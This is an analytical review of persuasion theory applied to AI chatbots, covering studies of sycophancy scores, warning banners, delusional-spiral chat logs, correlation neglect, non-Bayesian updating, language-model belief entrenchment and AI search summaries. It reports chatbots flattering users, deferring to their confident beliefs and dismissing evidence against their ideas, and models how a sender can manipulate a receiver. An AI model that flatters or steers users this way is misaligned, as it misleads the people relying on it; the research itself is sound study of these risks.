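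In August 2026, scores for the leading companies' flagship models in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a model that would otherwise treat a claim as a toss-up expresses about 65% support when the user is 90% sure of it instead of undecided. All the models deferred more when the user assigned them a task that took the claim for granted, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. On these tasks, flagship scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19. So someone who asks whether a treatment works may get a more independent answer than someone who asks for a plan that assumes it works.

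These scores can't be used directly as $\pi$ in the simulation, because they measure how far the chatbot's position shifts, while $\pi$ is how often the chatbot is sycophantic. They also reflect a slanted choice of evidence only to the extent that a reader would take the reply as support for the claim.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether telling people about sycophancy helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no banner above the chat, a banner that said only that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or a banner with the same warning that added that this behavior had been shown to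 harm relationships and well-being.

The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. They did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or their willingness to apologize and make amends. The estimated reductions in feeling right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and neither was statistically significant. These results don't rule out a meaningful effect, because the confidence intervals extend to reductions of about 0.2, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment compares warnings with one another and doesn't measure the total influence of the sycophancy.

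In the simulation, awareness made catastrophic spirals much rarer. Simulated users know how a sycophantic chatbot selects its replies and can calculate how much to discount each one, whereas people who see a warning banner learn only that the chatbot "may" agree with them. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the warnings didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt. If the influence works through those feelings, a more accurate picture of the source won't remove it, and Bayesian updating is the wrong model for it.

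This behavior is common in records of real spirals. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user, and that the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. The logs come from people who had already spiraled, so they can't show how common spirals are or what the same people would have believed without a chatbot.

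### Persuaders who supply the interpretation

People can also misjudge how someone chose an explanation. In the examples so far, the sender controls what evidence the receiver gets. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who release no evidence and instead offer an interpretation of facts the receiver already has. The receiver adopts either this interpretation or her own default, whichever makes the known facts more probable given her prior, and then applies Bayes' rule. She doesn't account for the persuader having seen the facts first and chosen an interpretation to fit them.

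In one example, an investor thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and she would invest in one that had at least a 50% chance of being good. She is looking at a fund that had high returns last year. She believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, which gives high returns an overall probability of 35% and this fund a 43% chance of being good. A broker tells her that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns. The broker's reading also gives high returns a probability of 35%, so it explains the data as well as hers does, and the model assumes that she accepts the persuader's reading when there is a tie. She now puts the chance that the fund is good at 57%, and she invests.

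The broker could not have convinced the investor that high returns prove a fund is good. Only 20% of funds would then have high returns, so the investor's own reading would explain them better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, in general, a reading that makes the facts unsurprising can't also make them very informative. If the receiver is willing to consider any reading, the highest belief a persuader can produce in any state is that state's prior probability divided by the probability that the receiver's default reading gave to the data. Here, that is 0.2 / 0.35 = 0.57.

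People who know the correct interpretation of the data can often still be persuaded of a false one. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded, and that all five had the same chance of success. An investor who began with every success rate equally likely would put the next startup's chances at 57%. A persuader says that the entrepreneur has changed and that only the last three count, which raises the figure to 80%. This exact record has a probability of 1.7% under the true interpretation and 8.3% under the false one, so the investor prefers the false one. Random data are especially easy to exploit because even the correct interpretation never fits them very well.

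Unlike the sycophantic chatbot, these persuaders can violate Bayes plausibility. Suppose the fund investor's own reading is correct and the broker has a story for either result. If returns were low, the broker can say that good funds always start slowly, and by the same formula, this can raise the investor's belief to 0.2 / 0.65 = 0.31. High returns occur 35% of the time, so the average belief is 0.35 × 0.57 + 0.65 × 0.31 = 0.4, twice the prior. The two stories contradict each other, but each investor hears only one of them.

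The prior is also the wrong baseline for the broker's influence. The investor's belief rose from 20% to 57%, but she would have reached 43% from her own reading of the data, so the broker is responsible for only 14 of the 37 percentage points. A researcher who asked for her belief before she saw last year's returns would miss the 43% figure.

Competition can produce the opposite error. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when a prosecutor and a defense lawyer argue over what the same evidence means, a juror open to any interpretation reaches the same verdict as on the prior alone. If the juror's belief had moved far enough to change the verdict, the lawyer hurt by the change could offer an interpretation in which the evidence was to be expected all along, and it would fit the evidence better. The lawyers seem to have had no influence when measured from the prior, although together they stopped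 the juror from learning anything from the evidence.

An AI system that explains a user's medical results or her company's sales figures is in much the same position as the broker. It also talks to each user separately. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give examples in which private readings tailored to each of two people persuade both, though no shared message could. Their results depend on receivers being unable to come up with rival readings themselves, which is more plausible for a medical scan than for a quarrel with a friend.

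### Ten copies of one message

Correlation neglect means treating related sources as if they were independent. Take the claim with a prior of 0.3 again, and a message that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who hears $m$ copies of this message and counts each as separate evidence ends up with a belief $\mu_m$ given by

$$\frac{\mu_m}{1-\mu_m} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 1.5^m$$

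One copy raises her belief to 0.39 and ten copies raise it to 0.96, although the correct belief is still 0.39. She might get the copies from ten websites that reworded the same AI-generated article, or from several chatbots that learned from the same source. The users in the lock-in model make a similar mistake when they count their own evidence again after an AI system has repeated it to them.

Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, calculate how much a sender can gain from this. Their receiver knows how reliable each message is by itself but wrongly assumes that the messages are independent. If the prosecutor has $m$ experts repeat a single result, he can get an innocent defendant convicted with probability $(0.3/0.7)^{1/m}$. This is 0.43 with one expert, as in the original trial, and 0.92 with ten. With ten experts, the judge convicts 94% of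 all defendants, compared with at most 60% when she understands the source, and only 36% of her verdicts are right. Her average belief in guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.47, so this deception also violates Bayes plausibility.

With enough messages, the sender can make the receiver believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the sender wants her to put a probability of at least 2/3 on the false one. With one message, he can succeed a third of the time. With ten messages, each correct 60% of the time, he can succeed two thirds of the time. He makes all ten correct in a third of cases and exactly four correct in the rest, which keeps each message's accuracy at 60%. When only four are correct, the other six point to the false state. The receiver believes the messages are independent, so she considers the false state more than twice as likely as the true one. Levy and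 colleagues prove that the sender's success rate approaches 100% as the number of messages grows.

They describe this as a worst case, in which the sender can coordinate any number of messages and the receiver suspects nothing. A person who noticed that ten articles used the same examples would discount them at least somewhat. But checking each source separately wouldn't help her, because every message is exactly as reliable as she thinks.

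Correlation neglect is easy to confuse with a failure to follow Bayes' rule, since both can produce beliefs that are far too extreme. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out differences that help tell them apart. A person with correlation neglect responds correctly to a single message, and the order of several messages doesn't affect her final belief. If someone overreacts to a single message whose reliability she knows, or reaches a different conclusion when the same messages come in a different order, the problem is how she updates.

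## When people do not follow Bayes' rule

A judge can know exactly how the prosecutor selects his evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) study how far a prosecutor can persuade such a judge. They change only how the receiver (here, the judge) updates his beliefs, and keep the rest of the standard model, including a sender (the prosecutor) who applies Bayes' rule correctly.

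### The distortion function

With many kinds of faulty updating, the receiver's belief after a message depends only on her prior and on what a perfect Bayesian would have believed. If $\nu_m$ is the correct posterior after message $m$ and $\mu_m$ is the belief she actually forms, then $\mu_m = D(\nu_m)$, where $D$ is the distortion function for her prior.

For example, suppose the judge always keeps a quarter of the weight on her prior, so that

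$$D(\nu) = 0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75\,\nu$$

Psychologists call it conservatism when people update their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. After the prosecutor's usual message *g*, the correct posterior is 0.5, but the judge reaches only 0.45 and acquits. To bring her to 0.5, he needs a message with a correct posterior of 0.567.

Bayes plausibility still applies to the correct posteriors. If $D$ is invertible, an analyst can therefore convert the receiver's beliefs back into correct ones and average those:

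$$\sum_m \tau_m\, D^{-1}(\mu_m) = \mu_0$$

The prosecutor's best rule leaves this judge with a belief of 0.5 or 0.075, when the correct posteriors are 0.567 and 0 respectively. The correct posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so *g* must occur in 0.3 / 0.567 = 53% of cases. She therefore convicts at most 53% of defendants, compared with 60% for a Bayesian judge. Concavification gives the same answer if the prosecutor plots his payoff against the correct posterior, which moves the step on the graph from 0.5 to 0.567, and then draws the lines as before.

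Like the judge who moves only halfway in Pan and colleagues' model, this judge benefits from conservatism. Her verdicts are right 77% of the time instead of 70%. The benefit is greatest when she keeps five sevenths of the weight on her prior. Only conclusive proof would then persuade her to convict, so the prosecutor would reveal everything and all her verdicts would be right.

### No message and an empty message

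An empty message is one that is equally likely in every state, such as a report with no information about guilt. It leaves a Bayesian at her prior, so in the standard model it has the same effect as silence. De Clippel and Zhang point out that the two can differ for other receivers, because the belief after an empty message, $D(\mu_0)$, may not equal the prior, $\mu_0$. There are then two possible baselines, what the receiver believes if she hears nothing and what she believes after an empty message. De Clippel and Zhang measure the sender's gain from the first.

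The two baselines differ for a judge who neglects base rates, meaning that she gives too little weight to how common guilt is among defendants. The economist David Grether's updating rule includes this error:

$$\mu_m(\omega) = \frac{\pi(m|\omega)^{\beta}\,\mu_0(\omega)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\omega'} \pi(m|\omega')^{\beta}\,\mu_0(\omega')^{\alpha}}$$

Bayes' rule is the case where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the receiver gives too little weight to base rates. She reads too little into the message if $\beta$ is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. De Clippel and Zhang require $\alpha$ to be positive, so a receiver who ignores base rates entirely is the limiting case as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

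An empty message raises that judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, because the message is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent and she considers nothing else. If the prosecutor files a blank report on every defendant, she will convict all 100, of whom 70 are innocent. The table compares four judges, with $\beta = 1$ for the last two.

| Judge | Belief after an empty message | Most convictions possible | Verdicts then right |
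|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.30 | 60% | 70% |
| Keeps a quarter of the weight on the prior | 0.30 | 53% | 77% |
| Partly neglects base rates ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.40 | 76% | 54% |
| Ignores base rates | 0.50 | 100% | 30% |

The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an effect. With the judge who partly neglects base rates, the prosecutor's best rule gives her an average belief of 0.38. This is 0.08 above her belief if he stays silent, but 0.02 below her belief after an empty message.

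An empty message can also work against a sender. Suppose 70% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 60% likely. If the prosecutor files no report, she convicts everyone. But if she ignores base rates when she reads a report, a blank one lowers her belief in guilt to 50% and she acquits everyone. Even the prosecutor's best investigation would get only 90% of defendants convicted, so he does better by filing nothing.

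*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which participants gave the prior almost no weight. They estimated the probability that a person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. The researchers told some participants that the person came from a group with 30% engineers, and told others 70%. Without further information, participants answered 0.3 and 0.7. They then read about a 30-year-old man named Dick, who was married, able, motivated and well liked. The researchers had written this sketch to contain nothing relevant to his profession, but participants in both groups answered 0.5. They may have assumed that the sketch was there for a reason, but a sketch that fits both professions equally well should leave the estimates at 0.3 and 0.7.

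Biases toward a particular conclusion can have a similar effect. In de Clippel and Zhang's model of a firm and a customer, suppose the product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she buys if she expects at least 0.6. Her prior estimate is 0.5, so she doesn't buy. If she likes the brand, any message may pull her a quarter of the way toward believing the product is worth 0.9. A brochure with no information then raises her estimate to 0.6, and she buys.

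The no-message baseline measures a sender's total influence. The empty-message baseline would show no influence for the prosecutor with the blank reports, although his reports led to 100 convictions. It measures only the influence that came from the content. A user whose belief moves by 0.2 after a fluent chatbot reply might have moved by 0.1 after an equally fluent reply with no relevant information. Comparing the reply with silence can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of receiving a fluent reply.

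### Which mistakes have a distortion function

De Clippel and Zhang show that a distortion function exists exactly when the receiver's belief depends only on her prior and on how likely the message is in each state relative to the others. Her belief can't depend on the message's label or on which other messages might have arrived. Conservatism, Grether's rule and many forms of motivated reasoning meet this condition.

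A person who follows Bayes' rule can appear to break it if her prior differs from the sender's. If the analyst uses the sender's prior as the baseline, an uninformative message will seem to change her belief even though she still holds her own prior.

Correlation neglect can't be described by a distortion function, because the receiver's belief depends on how many related messages the sender used. Another mistake that can't be described this way is reading each section of a report separately and averaging the resulting beliefs. A reader who does this still has an average belief across all possible reports equal to her prior, so someone can satisfy Bayes plausibility without following Bayes' rule.

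A distortion function that describes how a receiver responds to one message may also fail to describe how she responds to two. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* points out that different series of messages can lead a Bayesian to the same posterior but leave a biased receiver with different beliefs. Suppose the judge who partly neglects base rates treats each new belief as her next prior. One blank report raises her belief that the defendant is guilty from 0.30 to 0.40, and a second raises it to 0.45. In the two-step setting of *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), where the second message can depend on the first, a prosecutor could send her a blank report before investigating and get her to convict 87% of defendants instead of 76%.

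### No general ranking of updating rules

De Clippel and Zhang prove that for any two different updating rules with invertible distortion functions, one of which may be Bayes' rule, there is at least one persuasion problem in which the sender does better against a receiver who uses the first rule, and another in which he does better against one who uses the second. A receiver who makes mistakes is therefore not always easier to manipulate than a Bayesian, and a stubborn receiver is not always harder to manipulate.

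Conservatism can only hurt a sender like the prosecutor, whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth, because it shrinks the range of beliefs he can produce. But in one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, the sender's payoff does depend on the truth. An employee named Abe investigates a new venture that is equally likely to succeed or fail. His manager will give the job to Abe if the prospects look good, but to his colleague Bob if the chance of success looks higher than 80%. If Abe gets the job, he gains 1 if the venture succeeds and loses 2 if it fails.

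If the manager is Bayesian, Abe has to keep his good news vague enough that her belief rises no higher than 80%, and his expected payoff is 0.25. If she instead keeps a tenth of the weight on her prior, he can send news that would justify a belief of 83% to a Bayesian without losing the job to Bob. He then takes on fewer bad ventures, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30.

A bias can also help the receiver. If the customer is Bayesian, the firm recommends its product whenever the value is above 0.2, and she gains nothing on average from following the advice. Suppose instead that she distrusts the brand, and after every message her estimate of the product's value is a third of the way from the Bayesian estimate to 0.2. The firm then has to recommend the product only when its value is above 0.6, which is exactly when she should buy. If her estimate were more than halfway to 0.2, no message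 could persuade her to buy, even if the product were perfect.

The theorem applies to all persuasion problems at once, so it doesn't rule out comparisons in a particular setting. It also excludes correlation neglect, which makes a receiver at least as easy to persuade as a Bayesian in every problem. But knowing that a receiver underreacts to evidence isn't enough to tell whether she is more or less manipulable than a Bayesian, because that also depends on what the sender wants and which decision the receiver faces.

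### How people respond to weak and strong evidence

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews decades of experiments on how people update their beliefs. In the most common design, participants see a ball or card drawn from one of two containers and judge which container it came from. Benjamin concludes that people mostly infer too little from such evidence.

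Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that these experiments rarely used weak evidence. In the reviewed studies that showed participants a single draw, the draw always pointed to the right container at least 60% of the time. They gave 500 people a similar task with evidence that varied much more in strength. Participants saw one card from either a green deck, which had more spades, or a purple deck, which had more diamonds. The two decks were equally likely, so participants who saw a card that was right 55% of the time should have been 55% confident in the deck it pointed to.

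Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They treated very weak cards as if they were about twice as informative as they were. In an earlier version of the paper, dated March 2023, Augenblick and colleagues put the switch from overreaction to underreaction at cards that were right 64% of the time. They described the average response as

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

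where $S$ is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and $\hat S$ is the strength that people perceive. By this formula, a card that justifies a belief of 90% produces one of about 83%.

They explain that people usually know which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they treat it as closer to medium strength than it is. Participants with less consistent answers showed the pattern more strongly. The pattern also held in a second experiment with unequal priors, where participants neglected base rates only modestly. Real judges probably fall between the first and last rows of the earlier table.

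The same pattern appeared in another experiment, in which 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues also studied sports betting and stock index options. Nobody knows the correct belief in these markets, so they compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off, and this excess disappeared or reversed near the end. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so the experiments are cleaner evidence.

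If the judge responded like the average participant in the card experiment, the prosecutor's best single message would get about 57% of defendants convicted, close to the Bayesian figure. He might do better by splitting his case into small pieces. Suppose he presents ten independent findings, each 5% more likely if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, they should raise the judge's belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.41. If she overreacted to each one as the formula predicts, her belief would reach 0.51 and she would convict.

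A chatbot that offers many minor considerations over a long conversation could have the same advantage over one that cites a single decisive study. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react too little to the number of signals they receive, which would offset some of that advantage.

### Testing how language models update

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for one departure from Bayes' rule without needing to know the right answers. A Bayesian's current belief shouldn't predict the direction of its next change. They collect beliefs on many questions before and after a period of reasoning and fit the regression

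$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

The Martingale Score is the slope, $\beta_1$. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 changes by 0.06 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.2. When the score is positive, beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, all now superseded. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and acceptance decisions for a machine learning conference. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each stage of the reasoning.

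When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average scores per reasoning step were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. Telling models to think critically barely helped. The average was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without instructions. When a model instead debated a copy of itself on the forecasting questions, none of the scores was statistically significant.

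In forecasting, setups with higher Martingale Scores tended to be less accurate. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Step-by-step setups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and those near 0.04 did worse. He et al. describe the link as causal, but a correlation across setups doesn't rule out another factor that made some of them both entrenched and inaccurate. They did not establish the link for conference papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of the truth.

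More recent models can make the opposite mistake when they receive new data. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and saw the results after each batch. All five overreacted to the results. Their beliefs moved more than their growing certainty justified, and their Martingale Scores were negative. The first update was about three times as large as the later ones. In He and colleagues' study, by contrast, the models mostly worked with material they already had.

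Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the score. If a measurement puts a belief too high, the next measurement will probably be lower, so random errors make even a perfect Bayesian seem to overreact. In their simulation of a Bayesian with noisy measurements, the uncorrected score was −0.035. When they corrected the score by using the measurement from one step earlier to predict the current belief, it rose to 0.002. Their finding of overreaction still holds after this correction. Independent measurement errors would have lowered He and colleagues' scores, so such errors can't explain the entrenchment.

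*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) in effect tested whether empty messages change a model's probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row while it could see its earlier answers, which contained no new facts. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Showing the model five of its own independently generated answers at the start removed most of the drift.

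### What the score can reveal about influence on people

A researcher could calculate the same score for people who report their beliefs before and after talking to a chatbot. The score would show whether their starting beliefs predicted how those beliefs changed, but not whether the chatbot pushed them toward an answer. If a chatbot raised everyone's belief by 0.1, the slope would be zero and the whole effect would appear in the intercept, $\beta_0$.

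The score can also miss conservatism. After the prosecutor's investigation, the average belief of the judge who keeps a quarter of the weight on her prior is still 0.3. Her average belief would equal her prior whatever the prior was, so her score is zero. The error appears only with later evidence. Suppose she then sees conclusive proof either way and again keeps a quarter of the weight on her current belief. If she was at 0.5, her belief rises to 0.55 on average, and if she was at 0.075, it falls to about 0.02. Her score for this second step is 0.25. This looks like entrenchment, but she is only catching up with evidence she underweighted earlier.

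People whose initial beliefs are too cautious can produce a high score even if they update correctly. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 70% of the time and 0.4 to claims that are true 30% of the time. If an honest source reveals the truth, their beliefs move to 0.7 and 0.3 on average, and the score is 1. A researcher would need to check the calibration of people's initial beliefs before treating a positive score as a sign of harm.

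A negative score is just as ambiguous. If people ignored base rates completely, an empty message would move every belief to 0.5 and produce a score of −1, which looks like extreme overreaction to evidence even though the message contained none. Measurement error also lowers the score. If people's starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and their reports have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, Akke and colleagues' formula gives a perfect Bayesian a score of −0.2. Asking participants for their belief twice before the conversation would allow the same correction, provided the errors in the two reports are unrelated. They would be related if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

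## Influence through what people pay attention to

Suppose a court file contains a forensic report that settles whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge would otherwise have read it. Instead, she reads an AI assistant's summary of the file, which contains no information about guilt. Her belief that the defendant is guilty stays at her prior of 0.3, and she acquits, which is her default action. Every measure that starts from the prior therefore puts the assistant's influence at zero.

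With the report, her belief would have gone to 1 for the 30% of defendants who are guilty and to 0 for the other 70%. Her actual belief therefore differs from the one she would have held by an average of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time instead of 100%. A sender who wanted acquittals would gain 30 of them per 100 defendants this way. In the standard model he could gain nothing, because the judge acquits by default.

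The standard model misses this because it assumes the judge reads every message without effort and would learn nothing without the sender. When she has other sources, the right baseline is what she would have learned without the system. Here she would have learned the whole truth, so that baseline is the same as the full-information one. More often, people would have read something less conclusive, or nothing at all.

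A judge who knew the summary was empty would go on to read the report if it was worth the effort. So the summary can replace the report only if she thinks it covers what is in the report, has run out of time, or no longer comes across the report.

### When reading takes effort

Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models a receiver who chooses how much effort to put into reading the sender's message. She makes this choice after seeing the signaling rule the sender has picked, but before seeing the message. Her effort sets the probability that she takes the message in. If she doesn't take it in, she acts on her prior. The sender therefore has to persuade her to read as well as to act.

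In the trial, suppose reading the prosecutor's findings costs the judge 0.1, where a just verdict is worth 1. Under his usual best rule, she would be right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without reading, so she doesn't read and acquits everyone. To make reading worthwhile, he has to reduce the share of innocent defendants for whom he sends *g* from 3/7 to 2/7. She then convicts 50% of defendants and is right 80% of the time.

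| Cost of reading | Convictions | Just verdicts | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 90% | 0.135 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 100% | 0.21 |
| Above 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0 |

A busier judge gets better information, up to the point where she is too busy to read anything. She is no better off, because the extra accuracy only just makes up for her effort. Dall'Ara proves that the sender also reveals more when paying attention takes a little effort, in a setting where that effort is known and the same for all receivers, but their alternatives differ and the sender can't observe them.

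In that setting, the sender does best by revealing bad news exactly and lumping good news together. A company might report the exact quality of a poor product but say only that a better one is above some cutoff. If the sender also earns money from attention, as a media owner does from advertising, splitting the good news into two grades can work better. Only people whose alternative is about as good as they expect the product to be will read the message, since the rest already know what they will do. A study that makes every participant read the message therefore misses how people decide whether to read it.

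Suppose the prosecutor's findings are free to read, but the judge can also read the conclusive report, which lowers her payoff by 0.1. If his message left her belief in guilt at 0.5, she would read the report. To stop her from checking, the prosecutor has to leave her at least 90% sure of her verdict. The best he can do is raise her belief to 0.9 in a third of cases and lower it to 0 in the rest. She then convicts 33% of defendants and is right 97% of the time. If an assistant's summary displaces the report, the prosecutor can again get up to 60% of defendants convicted, so the assistant has increased his influence without telling the judge anything about guilt.

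### Leaving things out

Even a sender who only wants the receiver to decide well may do best to withhold information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a sender who cares how well the receiver decides but not how much effort it takes her. If there is a single issue, such as whether the defendant is guilty, he should always disclose everything. If there are several, she also chooses which ones to learn about, and he can sometimes improve her decisions by restricting information about one of them.

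Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), gives the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to his squared error. Paying attention takes effort, equal to a constant, $\kappa$, times the squared distance between his prior and his posterior. In this model, squared belief movement therefore measures the effort of learning.

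Suppose the three answers are equally common and $\kappa$ is 0.6. If the teacher explains everything, the student doesn't bother to learn which questions are uncertain. He learns only that an answer isn't false or that it isn't true, and his average squared error is 0.22. If the teacher instead presents about one in 15 of the true and false answers as uncertain, his error falls to about 0.045. The "uncertain" group is now a little closer to the other two in his beliefs, so he needs less effort to tell the groups apart, but the distinction matters just as much for his marks. He works harder than he would have chosen to and does better on the exam.

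Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, study a receiver who must make an effort to decipher the message itself. A well-meaning sender should keep messages simple. According to Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, this means giving a definite recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and full detail when it isn't, which makes the receiver attend more closely to the less clear cases. A sender with other interests, such as a retailer maximizing revenue, does best to add detail that distracts the receiver and makes mistakes more likely.

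Researchers therefore can't reliably infer harm from an omission or good intentions from completeness. They also can't find out what someone would have learned from a long document by listing its contents, because she might have skimmed it and missed the important part.

### Which option gets looked at first

What a person pays attention to can also change which option they choose, even when all the information is honest. Suppose a user is considering two apps, each equally likely to be good or bad. She reads reviews of one app at a time, and each review is right two thirds of the time. She installs the first app she becomes 80% sure is good, drops an app when her confidence that it is good falls to 20%, and installs nothing if she drops both.

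A good app passes this test 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. She installs the app she reads about first in 50% of cases, and the other in 25%. Being read about first doubles an app's chance of being installed, from 40% to 80% if it is good and from 10% to 20% if it is bad.

Her belief that a given app is good averages 0.5 in either order, as Bayes plausibility requires. She also installs an app 75% of the time in either order, so comparing her with someone who read nothing doesn't reveal the effect of the order. Detecting it requires comparing the order she followed with the one she would otherwise have followed.

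In *Attention Please!*, Gossner, Steiner and Stewart (2020) prove a general version of this result. They picture the evidence about each option as a shuffled deck of cards. Directing attention changes which deck the person draws from but not the cards in it, so the favored option reaches the point of approval sooner. With more than two options, the proof needs further conditions on how the person divides their attention. They suggest that an item's position in a list of search results is one way to direct attention. An assistant that discusses one product first could have the same effect.

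The result depends on the user being free to reject everything. If she had to install one of the apps and read about only one before deciding, attention to a bad app would make her less likely to install it. She would install it 20% of the time if she read about it, and 50% of the time if she read about the other one.

Gossner and colleagues point out that data on both beliefs and choices can distinguish influence through attention from ordinary advertising, which is supposed to change what people think of a product. They cite an experiment in which people chose products in the center of a display more often but didn't rate those brands any higher.

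### Senders who want attention itself

A platform that sells advertising may not care what its users believe or do, as long as they stay. Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, model a user who wants information for a decision and can leave at any time. In their example, two states are equally likely. The user gains 1 for the right choice, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 2 for each unit of time she spends. She can absorb only a limited amount of information at a time, so the platform can give her either frequent rough hints or occasional firm answers.

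If she could design the feed, she would choose fairly frequent hints that leave her 73% sure. The platform prefers rarer, more conclusive messages because she has to wait longer for them. It can keep making them rarer and more conclusive until she is only just willing to stay.

| | User designs the feed | Platform maximizes engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when she decides | 73% | 92% |
| Average time spent | 0.11 | 0.42 |
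| Mean squared movement | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Payoff after the cost of time | 0.24 | 0 |

The platform has served her better by any measure based on beliefs, since her belief moves further and her choice is right more often. But she has spent almost four times as long, and she is no better off than if she had guessed at the start. Hébert and Zhong prove that, in their main model, an engagement-maximizing platform always leaves the user with no net benefit. When she doesn't start at 50%, it may also send messages that make her less certain, for example by moving her from 30% toward 50%, so that she has a reason to keep reading.

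This result requires a platform that knows the user's preferences perfectly and can send any message. If each message can change her belief only slightly, the conflict can disappear and she may keep the whole benefit. Companies that sell chatbot subscriptions also have less reason to prolong a conversation than companies whose feeds show an advertisement every few seconds have to prolong scrolling.

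Serra-Garcia tested attention incentives in an experiment with people. Senders with these incentives passed on significantly less information, but it was no less accurate. Interested receivers asked for more information and ended up knowing more, while most receivers didn't ask and ended up with less knowledge and more biased beliefs. The average effect on knowledge would not show this difference between receivers.

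### AI summaries and the sources they replace

The best evidence that AI answers displace other sources comes from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with some search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, followed 1,065 people in the US for two weeks in January and February 2026. A browser extension removed the overviews for a randomly chosen group and left them in place for a control group. (A third group used Google's chatbot-style AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out that the results are only suggestive.)

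Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on 0.38 outside links on average when they saw the overview and 0.61 when they didn't. They clicked on no outside links in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. In a later account with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. They also found that people who clicked through stayed on the sites about as long in both groups.

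The experiment did not measure beliefs about anything people searched for. In a final survey, the two groups gave nearly identical answers about their satisfaction, the quality of results and how easy it was to find information. That doesn't show that they learned equally well. The judge with the empty summary might be satisfied too, because she doesn't know what was in the report.

The click figures help with the baseline. Even without an overview, more than half of these searches led to no outside visit, so an overview didn't always displace a source. With overviews, about 18 more searches per 100 ended without a visit. If each lost visit would have settled a question like the judge's, and every overview was uninformative, correct answers would fall by 0.18 × 30 = 5.4 percentage points. Both assumptions are extreme, and the effect could even be positive, since some of the pages people no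 longer visit are worse than the overview.

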